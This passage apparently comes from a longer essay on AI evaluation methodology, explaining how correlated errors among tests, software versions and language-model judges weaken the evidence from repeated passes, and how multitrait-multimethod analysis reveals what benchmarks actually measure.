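As before, each test passes 90 per cent of robust systems and 30 per cent of others. Among robust systems the tests are independent. If a system is not robust, there is a 0.2 chance that a flaw the tests share makes them all pass it. If that doesn't happen, each test passes it independently with probability 0.125. Each test's false-pass rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so evaluators could not discover the flaw by measuring these rates one test at a time.

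The likelihood ratio for *k* passes out of *k* tests is

0.9^*k* / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^*k*).

The table below shows the results when every test is passed, starting from a probability of 0.5. The middle column is calculated by multiplying likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the tests are independent.

| Passes in a row | Probability if the tests are independent | Probability with the common flaw |
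|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.64 |
| 16 | over 0.999 | 0.48 |

With the flaw, three passes support the claim hardly more than one does, and five support it no more than one. After sixteen passes, the claim is less probable than it was before any testing.

The flaw limits how strong the evidence can be, because at least 20 per cent of non-robust systems pass every test, however many there are. Even if every robust system always passed, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5, which would raise the probability to 0.83. The last column declines because robust systems sometimes fail. A non-robust system that has passed two tests probably has the flaw, so it passes the third with probability 0.95. A robust system passes the third with probability 0.9, so a third pass is slightly more likely if the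 claim is false.

Oddly, one failure would be reassuring here, because a system with the flaw never fails. Four passes and a failure therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 380. That figure is unreliable, since a real flaw would rarely guarantee a pass on every test. If systems with the flaw passed each test 90 per cent of the time, as robust systems do, a failure would not be evidence of the flaw's absence, and the ratio would stay below 5.

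Reducing the shared risk helps more than adding tests, as with the purification in Avery's experiments. If evaluators halved the flaw's probability to 0.1 and changed nothing else, three passes would raise the claim's probability to 0.88.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in several other settings. In their simplest example, archaeologists in Britain dig up a Roman pot and want to know whether it was made in Britain or Italy. They test it for a trace element found in British clay, and the test is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But 1 pot in 100 comes from a workshop that added the element, and such a pot tests positive 90 per cent of the time wherever it was made. Starting from even odds, five positive tests raise the probability that the pot is British to about 0.95. Twenty positive tests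 raise it to only about 0.62, because a pot that tests positive twenty times in a row probably came from such a workshop.

Gunn and colleagues also analysed police identity parades, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If 1 parade in 100 is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain. Confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more agree. They suggest that this is a sound basis for a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict.

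In their version, the flaw affects true and false hypotheses alike, so a very long run of agreement returns the probability to its starting point of 0.5. In the dose reader calculation, it affects only non-robust systems, so a very long run of passes would push the probability towards zero. Contamination is closer to their version, since a robust system may have memorised the notes too. The difference hardly matters with a handful of tests. If the flaw were equally common among robust systems, and 90 per cent of them still passed each test, five passes would again give a probability of 0.75.

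Gunn and colleagues also give an example from cryptography, in which a program checks whether a large number is prime. Each run accepts a non-prime number with a probability of at most 1/4, so 64 runs should reduce the risk to 1 in 2^128. But a memory error could make the program accept every number. For a computer that has been running for a month, they put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. The risk that a non-prime number passes every run is already smaller than that after 21 runs, so the other 43 add almost nothing, and memory that corrects its own errors would help far more.

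### Twenty-seven separately written programs

Tests built by different people may still share flaws. Software engineers hoped to avoid shared flaws in programs with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 trial inputs before entering the experiment.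 Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Programs written far apart also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

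Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one student remembered only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few categories of fault, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

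*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures partly to ambiguous instructions. But Knight and Leveson had rewritten the instructions after an earlier experiment exposed the ambiguities, and they thought none of the shared faults came from the wording. Clearer instructions would therefore probably not have made the programs independent.

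The extra programs were still useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about an order of magnitude more reliable than single programs. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and that at least two programs in an average group of three failed together on about 37 per million. If the programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on only about 1 per million. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

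### Why some inputs defeat many programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls it "difficulty".

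If someone picks a programmer and an input at random, the program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now suppose two programmers work separately. On any given input *x*, both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)², because nothing connects the two programmers. Over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

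P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. For example, if programs fail 40 per cent of the time on half the inputs and 60 per cent on the other half, the average failure rate is 0.5, but two programs fail together with probability 0.26, not 0.25.

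The gap is small there because the difficulties are similar. It is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment rarely failed, but an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs per million, compared with the 0.5 or so expected if failures were independent (the squared failure rate). On Eckhardt and Lee's model, variation in difficulty would explain nearly all the joint failures.

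The result applies to AI tests if we substitute systems for inputs and tests for programs. The difficulty θ is then the probability that a given non-robust system passes a randomly chosen test of a certain kind. In an earlier example, half of the non-robust systems passed each test with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.1. The mean difficulty is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so a non-robust system passes two tests with probability 0.3² + 0.04 = 0.13. In the common-flaw example, difficulty varies more between systems. It is 1 for a fifth of the non-robust systems and 0.125 for the rest. The mean is still 0.3, but the variance is 0.1225, so the probability of passing both tests rises to about 0.21.

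Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the programmers all come from the same population and so find the same inputs hard. If two groups found different inputs hard, their programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as the better outcome. Suppose half of the non-robust dose readers pass test A with probability 0.5 and test B with probability 0.1, and the other half do the reverse. Each test still has a false-pass rate of 30 per cent, but only 5 per cent of the non-robust readers pass both, compared with 9 per cent if the tests were independent. A second test is more likely to reduce joint failures in this way if it targets the systems that earlier tests missed, as Schupbach advises, than if another team simply writes a similar test.

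More versions can even do harm under majority voting. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, the majority of a large group will almost certainly get it wrong, whereas a single programmer has a 40 per cent chance of getting it right. Even when more versions help, correlation can raise the number needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system needs seventeen programs to bring its failure probability below 1 in a billion, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would give five.

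### The effective number

Statisticians have a convenient way to express such losses. Let φ be the correlation between the errors of two model judges. It is 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same items, and 0 if a mistake by one says nothing about the other. The average of *k* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*k*. If every pair of measurements has correlation φ, the variance of the average is instead

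σ² [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] / *k*.

An average of *n* independent measurements would have the same variance if

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

This *n* is the effective number. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. With a correlation φ of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones. Adding judges never raises the effective number above 1/φ, which is 2 in this case.

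The effective number of tests describes the precision of an average, so evaluators cannot use it directly to work out how much a run of passes supports a claim. In the common-flaw example, the correlation between tests among non-robust systems is 0.1225 / 0.21, or about 0.58. Going from three tests to five raises the effective number from 1.4 to 1.5, but the probability of the claim after unanimous passes falls from 0.78 to 0.75.

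### Nine model judges

Evaluators often ask several language models to mark the same answers and take the majority verdict, expecting models from different companies to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this expectation holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the main experiment, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges were already worth 1.96 independent ones, and by the same formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

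The majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 per cent. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same tendencies to err but voted independently, and the majority of these was right about 94 per cent of the time. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, but this explained only 7 per cent of the gap, or 13.5 per cent with finer categories of difficulty. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so some of the remaining correlation could come from items that people find easy and language models find hard. That would count as varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

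The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The odds that a unanimous verdict from this panel is right are therefore about 10 to 1, rather than the 5,000 to 1 that independence would imply.

Three other tasks gave similar results. Two used different collections of short texts, and in the third, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a request.

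| Task | Mean correlation | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Expected if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main experiment) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Rewording the instructions made almost no difference in the main experiment, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. Giving more accurate judges more weight also helped little. The reliable methods of combining votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four tasks, but evaluators would need the right answers to identify that judge.

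People's errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and estimated effective numbers of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the first three tasks. This comparison treats the annotators as interchangeable, and it probably understates how correlated their errors are. The right answer was whatever most of them chose, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Still, the difference is large enough that adding a few human judges to a panel would be worth trying.

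### Judges from different families

Kohli's judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, but there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent just because they are better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

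Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models of similar size. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Part of the reason may be that accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong. Many of them would choose the same tempting wrong answer, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error. Relying on the models' agreement would still be unsafe under either explanation, since evaluators face tempting wrong answers too.

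Shared errors also bias the scores from model judges. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. The judge gave credit whenever another model made the same mistake, so it generally overstated weaker models' accuracy, especially if they came from the same company. It understated stronger models' accuracy because it marked them down when they were right and it was wrong.

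An obvious remedy is to choose judges from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. Suppose two judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation φ. They both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + φ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Like Eckhardt and Lee's result, this adds a term for dependence to the value expected under independence. If each judge accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but using judges that each accept 15 per cent of false claims reduces it to 6.8 per cent. Two judges from the same family can therefore be better than two less accurate judges from different families.

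Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. For this comparison, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, rather than relying on its written verdicts. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the share was higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4. Some families contained only one model, which was less accurate, and this made the mixed pairs look worse. Without those families, the second type of probe gave 8.4 per cent for both kinds of pair.

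Results from probes might not hold for written verdicts, but Kohli's judges gave written verdicts and showed much the same thing. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Taking the best judge from each of the seven families gave an effective number of 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for sets of seven drawn from the nine judges. The fact that judges come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that they will make different mistakes.

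### What evaluators can measure without the right answers

All these figures about models come from models answering questions or judging claims with known answers, so they do not measure how strongly whole robustness tests correlate. Tests A and B of the dose reader use different notes, so their false passes might be less correlated than the verdicts of nine models reading the same sentences. They might also be more correlated, for example if developers trained their systems on both tests. The figures apply most directly when evaluators use a panel of model judges to score one test.

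To calculate φ, evaluators must know when each judge is wrong, and they can't tell from agreement alone, because two judges who agree may both be wrong. Collecting enough correct answers to check a panel of judges is manageable. Kohli's estimates stabilised after 200 to 300 labelled items, so evaluators could have clinicians mark a few hundred of the dose reader's answers and compare the judges' verdicts with the clinicians'. For whole tests, the equivalent error is a false pass, where a test passes a system that is not robust. To measure how often tests make this error together, evaluators would need many dose readers that they already knew were not robust.

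Two judges' separate error rates limit how often both can be wrong, even when nobody has measured how their errors overlap. If one judge accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, both will accept at most 5 per cent of them. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5 per cent, so the true figure could be ten times that. Evaluators still need to know the right answers to measure each judge's error rate.

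Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each judge pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must have made a mistake, and if two judges both do so, they must have accepted the same false claim. The proportion of pairs of claims on which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

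For the dose reader, evaluators could ask two judges to assess two statements separately, one that an answer matches the note and one that it differs from the note. Suppose they do this for 100 answers, and both judges accept the false statement for 10 of them. For 6 of those 10, both judges also accept the true statement. The evaluators can count these 6 contradictions without knowing the correct doses. The other 4 cases look exactly like correct agreement, because each judge accepts one statement and rejects the other.

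The floor can therefore miss many shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes too often, the floor accounted for between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the set of claims. The only guaranteed maximum is the proportion of pairs in which both judges accept the same statement, since in principle that statement could be false every time, and this is usually far too high to be useful. Training judges to answer such pairs consistently could bring the floor almost to zero without reducing the errors they share, because they would seldom contradict themselves.

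## Whether benchmarks that share a name measure the same property

Even tests with unrelated errors cannot confirm one another if they measure different properties, and a benchmark's name does not reliably show what it measures. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) includes in its robustness category benchmarks that vary a model's instructions, benchmarks that use data unlike its training data, and benchmarks that give it unreliable software tools. A system might pass all three kinds without any one result making the others more credible.

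Psychologists met this problem decades earlier with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske's procedure for checking such tests also works on benchmarks.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. The trait is the property the test should measure, such as honesty, and the method is the way of measuring it, such as asking classmates for ratings. Both affect the scores, so to separate their effects, they recommend measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

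Suppose evaluators rank 50 dose readers on two properties, resistance to typing errors and resistance to unfamiliar layouts. They measure each property twice, once by having the system fill in a form that a program checks, and once by having it write a sentence that a model judge marks. The four rankings might correlate as follows.

| | Typing errors, program | Layouts, program | Typing errors, judge |
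|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts, program | 0.45 | | |
| Typing errors, judge | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Layouts, judge | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Convergent validity means that measures of the same property agree. The tests here do, correlating at 0.60 for typing errors and 0.55 for layouts, although their scoring differs. Discriminant validity means that measures of the same property agree more than measures of different properties do. The tests meet this requirement too, because those with neither property nor scoring in common correlate at only 0.20. They also meet a stricter version, because 0.60 and 0.55 exceed the correlations of 0.45 and 0.50 between tests of different properties with the same scoring.

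The rise from 0.20 to 0.45 or 0.50 is a method effect. Using the same program or judge to score both resistance to typing errors and resistance to new layouts makes the two seem more closely related than they are.

Real tests often do much worse. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of one another's honesty. But the courtesy and honesty ratings correlated at only 0.13 and 0.14 with word-association tests of the same traits. Children probably gave classmates they liked high marks for everything, which someone who saw only the ratings might have mistaken for evidence that polite children are honest.

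A later study found that attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which seemed to show that people have a general attitude to authority. But the correlations between interviews and a checklist were 0.19 and 0.08.

Campbell and Fiske also describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many cases in between. Rerunning test A with new typing errors would therefore mostly measure its reliability, even if the two results matched closely.

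What counts as a trait depends on the question. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike published correlations between parts of a social intelligence test and parts of a mental alertness test. Three parts of the social test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.47 or more with the parts of the other test that used similar tasks, so there was no evidence of a separate social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same numbers to ask about memory, comprehension and vocabulary, treating social and abstract content as two methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity. An evaluator interested in robustness in general might likewise treat typing errors and layouts as two ways of measuring it, whereas someone choosing a system for a hospital where staff make many typing errors would treat them as separate properties.

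### Why a method effect matters for independence

Wimsatt counts the matrix as a form of robustness analysis, which requires methods that are at least partly independent. On this reading, a method effect is a failure of independence. In the invented example, the two tests share a judge, which makes their scores agree more than the properties they measure would justify. The scores would therefore still be somewhat correlated among systems that were equally resistant to typing errors and equally resistant to new layouts.

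The matrix can reveal this even when nobody knows which systems are truly robust, which is a considerable advantage over checking for joint false passes. But it can reveal only effects that differ between methods. If some systems had memorised the notes behind all four tests, they would do well on every test and all the correlations would rise.

Campbell and Fiske warned against taking a correlation such as 0.60 at face value, because any overlap between the methods also inflates it. Its margin over the 0.20 correlation between unrelated tests is more informative. They thought such relative evidence might be all that researchers could hope for in practice.

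### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. They could not build a full matrix because the benchmarks had not been designed to measure every property by every method, so they gave each benchmark one of eleven labels based on what its makers said it measured. Four labels were for capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven were for safety, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They compared how the benchmarks ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

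They excluded eight benchmarks, leaving 48. Four were so easy that they didn't separate the best models from the middling ones. The other four seemed to rank models by whether they answered in the expected format. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get these right, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

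Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. For refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so the safety benchmarks often lacked convergence. Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but they did so whether or not they shared a label. They therefore lacked discrimination, since their labels were almost no help in predicting which benchmarks would agree, except for summarisation.

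Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for older and newer models.

| Result | All models | Before October 2024 | October 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average same-label correlation, capability minus safety | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Capability benchmarks, same label minus different labels | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Correlation of refusal with over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
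| Bias scores, same benchmark minus same group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Benchmarks for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, show discriminant validity. They were designed to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss, and models that did well on one type of benchmark tended to do badly on the other.

In the last row, scores for racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. This is a large method effect, similar to the one in the schoolchildren's ratings, where who did the rating mattered more than what they rated.

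Desai and colleagues also estimated how well a shared label and a shared scoring format predict that two benchmarks will agree. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they classified format only by whether a model judge scores the benchmark, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label had no positive effect. Replacing the judge on four benchmarks with another model hardly changed these results.

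This comparison, which covered benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, is weaker evidence than the one about bias. Model judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, but it is only one case. Replacing the judge with another language model is also a limited check, because such judges often make the same mistakes.

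Accuracy scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so an improvement in reasoning could look like a reduction in bias.

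A weak correlation between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, because they may measure different but legitimate parts of one concept. Desai and colleagues stress that safety concepts may have several dimensions, and compare them to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not go together. Their labels were also broad, because the benchmarks' makers often described only vaguely what they were measuring. Desai and colleagues treat a weak correlation as a reason to look more closely at the questions, as they did with BBQ.

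### Whether robustness is one property

None of the eleven labels was robustness, so these results do not show directly whether robustness benchmarks agree. For *AgentPerturb*, which provides closer evidence, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI agents on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks that use several software tools. Each task had an ordinary version and twelve disturbed versions. The disturbances removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions.

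Xu and colleagues measured an agent's robustness by the percentage of its ordinary score that it lost. The results are hard to summarise, as four of the ten show.

| Model | APEX-Agents, ordinary | APEX-Agents, disturbed | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 22.1% |
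| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 23.6% |

Across all ten models, losses on the professional-task benchmark and the software-task benchmark have a rank correlation of only about 0.05, so an agent's loss on one was practically no help in predicting its loss on the other. With so few models, though, the true correlation could easily be 0.5 or −0.5.

The correlation between the two benchmarks also depends on the measure. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the most, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the higher score on the disturbed tasks. The correlation is 0.05 when evaluators compare losses and about 0.58 when they compare disturbed scores. The dose reader's claim sets a maximum error rate, so it concerns performance under disturbance, not the size of the loss. However, the ordinary scores correlate at about 0.42, so much of the agreement between disturbed scores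 could come from general ability.

The twelve disturbances can also be roughly sorted by type and by place. Disturbances in the same place, such as missing and incorrect procedures, tended to harm the same models on the same tasks, while disturbances of the same type in different places had less similar effects. A benchmark for "missing information" might therefore measure a less unified property than one for "faulty instructions".

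The claim about the dose reader covers both typing errors and unfamiliar layouts, so evaluators need to test both even if resistance to one is unrelated to resistance to the other. But if the two are unrelated, evaluators cannot use the layout test to detect a false pass on the typing test. They would need a second test of typing errors.

### The link with general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues had already asked whether safety scores mostly reflect how capable a model is. They found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. Desai and colleagues found the same tendency for benchmarks labelled as measuring ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, but it was weaker. Ignoring sign, these benchmarks' correlations with capability benchmarks were on average only 0.04 stronger than their correlations with benchmarks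 for other safety concepts.

Results for robustness conflict. Xu and colleagues found a weak link between robustness and capability that was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, but V4-Pro lost 4.4 per cent of its score on APEX-Agents and V4-Flash lost 46.6 per cent. *None of the Others* (2025) altered the answer options in multiple-choice questions to separate reasoning from memory. On the English version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models with higher original scores tended to lose less, but the correlation of −0.47 was also not statistically significant.

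Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) report a far stronger link in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine models on questions from six datasets, using 24 versions of each question with changes such as rewording, stray characters and different examples. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave equivalent answers to all 24 versions. Performance explained 92.4 per cent of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were right 95 to 97 per cent of the time, they were consistent on 81 to 94 per cent of the questions. If each answer had been right by chance at the same rate, they would have been consistent on only 33 to 54 per cent.

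These findings conflict less than they seem to. The six datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, and models answer easy questions consistently and hard ones inconsistently, which partly explains the high figure. The figure does not show that capability predicts which of two models will be more robust on the same task. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two models differed by one point in performance, but one was consistent on 78 per cent of questions and the other on 56 per cent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied only small changes that preserve meaning, and say that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or tool use.

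They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because robustness will improve as models master each task. That may be reasonable for rewordings of easy questions, but it would be risky for the dose reader, which is claimed to be robust to unfamiliar layouts and to writers who want it to fail.

More capable dose readers may really be more robust, and a good robustness benchmark should then give them higher scores, so a strong correlation with capability would not by itself discredit the benchmark. The correlation is a problem when evaluators cite the robustness score as evidence beyond the capability score, because the robustness score may add little new information.

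### Hidden factors and maps of expected relations

One response is to use statistics to infer the properties behind the scores. A latent-factor model, a method borrowed from research on human abilities, assumes that a few hidden abilities explain why scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the factors extracted this way tend to reflect the size of the language model. Larger language models score higher on nearly every benchmark, so size explains most of the correlation between scores.

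Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, estimates an AI model's abilities partly from its size, then uses those abilities to explain its benchmark scores, allowing for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor models did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

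The other main proposal starts from theory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to write down how a property should relate to others before they build a benchmark for it. This account is called a nomological network, an idea psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske developed their matrix partly because the nomological network came without a practical method.

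In Freiesleben's example, a theory of human abilities implies that reasoning scores should rise with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers design and check benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combine them into a reasoning score. They then test whether this score has the correlations the theory predicts. If it does not, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong, and researchers cannot tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers have only begun to develop good standards for them.

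A factor model can show that several benchmarks measure something in common, but somebody still has to decide whether to call it robustness. Evaluators who draw a map make that decision in advance, but they need a theory, and there is no body of research on robustness comparable to the decades of work on human reasoning. Evaluators of the dose reader could still start with modest expectations. Systems should rank similarly on resistance to typing errors whether a program or a judge does the scoring, and this resistance should be more closely related to reading misspelled drug names than to handling new layouts. If the results contradicted these expectations, the evaluators would at least know which tests to examine.

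Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) sketch part of such a map in *Coordinates of Capability*. They treat instability as a single trait and list five ways to measure it: rewording a question, giving the model a different role, prolonging the conversation, changing the language and changing how the model reasons. A model whose answers shift under all five would be unstable in general, while one whose answers shift only between languages would have a narrower problem. The scheme is theoretical, and Xu and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that instability is one trait. The scheme also would not suit the dose reader. Sakhawat and colleagues restrict it to cases where a small change in the text makes a small change in meaning, so they exclude arithmetic and computer code. Doses present the same problem, because misplacing a decimal point changes the text slightly but the meaning greatly.

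### Good rankings and wrong verdicts

All these methods compare many systems, but a hospital wants to know about one. Suppose 50 dose readers take two tests, and both tests rank 49 of them in the same order. The remaining system comes top on the first test, because it has memorised that test's notes, but last on the second. The correlation between the two rankings is still 0.88. If that system had memorised the notes for both tests, it could come top on both, and the correlation could be 1.

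A correlation also ignores how high the scores are. Suppose five systems make 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 8 errors per 100 doses in hospitals, and two tests each halve these rates because their notes are too easy. Both tests rank the systems in the same order as the hospital results. But three systems stay within the limit of 2 errors per 100 on the tests, and only one does in hospitals. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a milder version of this problem with reworded questions, where benchmarks remained reasonable for comparing models but overestimated how well the models performed.

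Low correlations can also mislead. If all 50 systems made between 0.5 and 0.6 errors per 100 doses, chance would largely determine their order on each test, and the rankings might be unrelated. Both tests could still correctly show that every system meets the claim. For a similar reason, Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that were too easy for most models.

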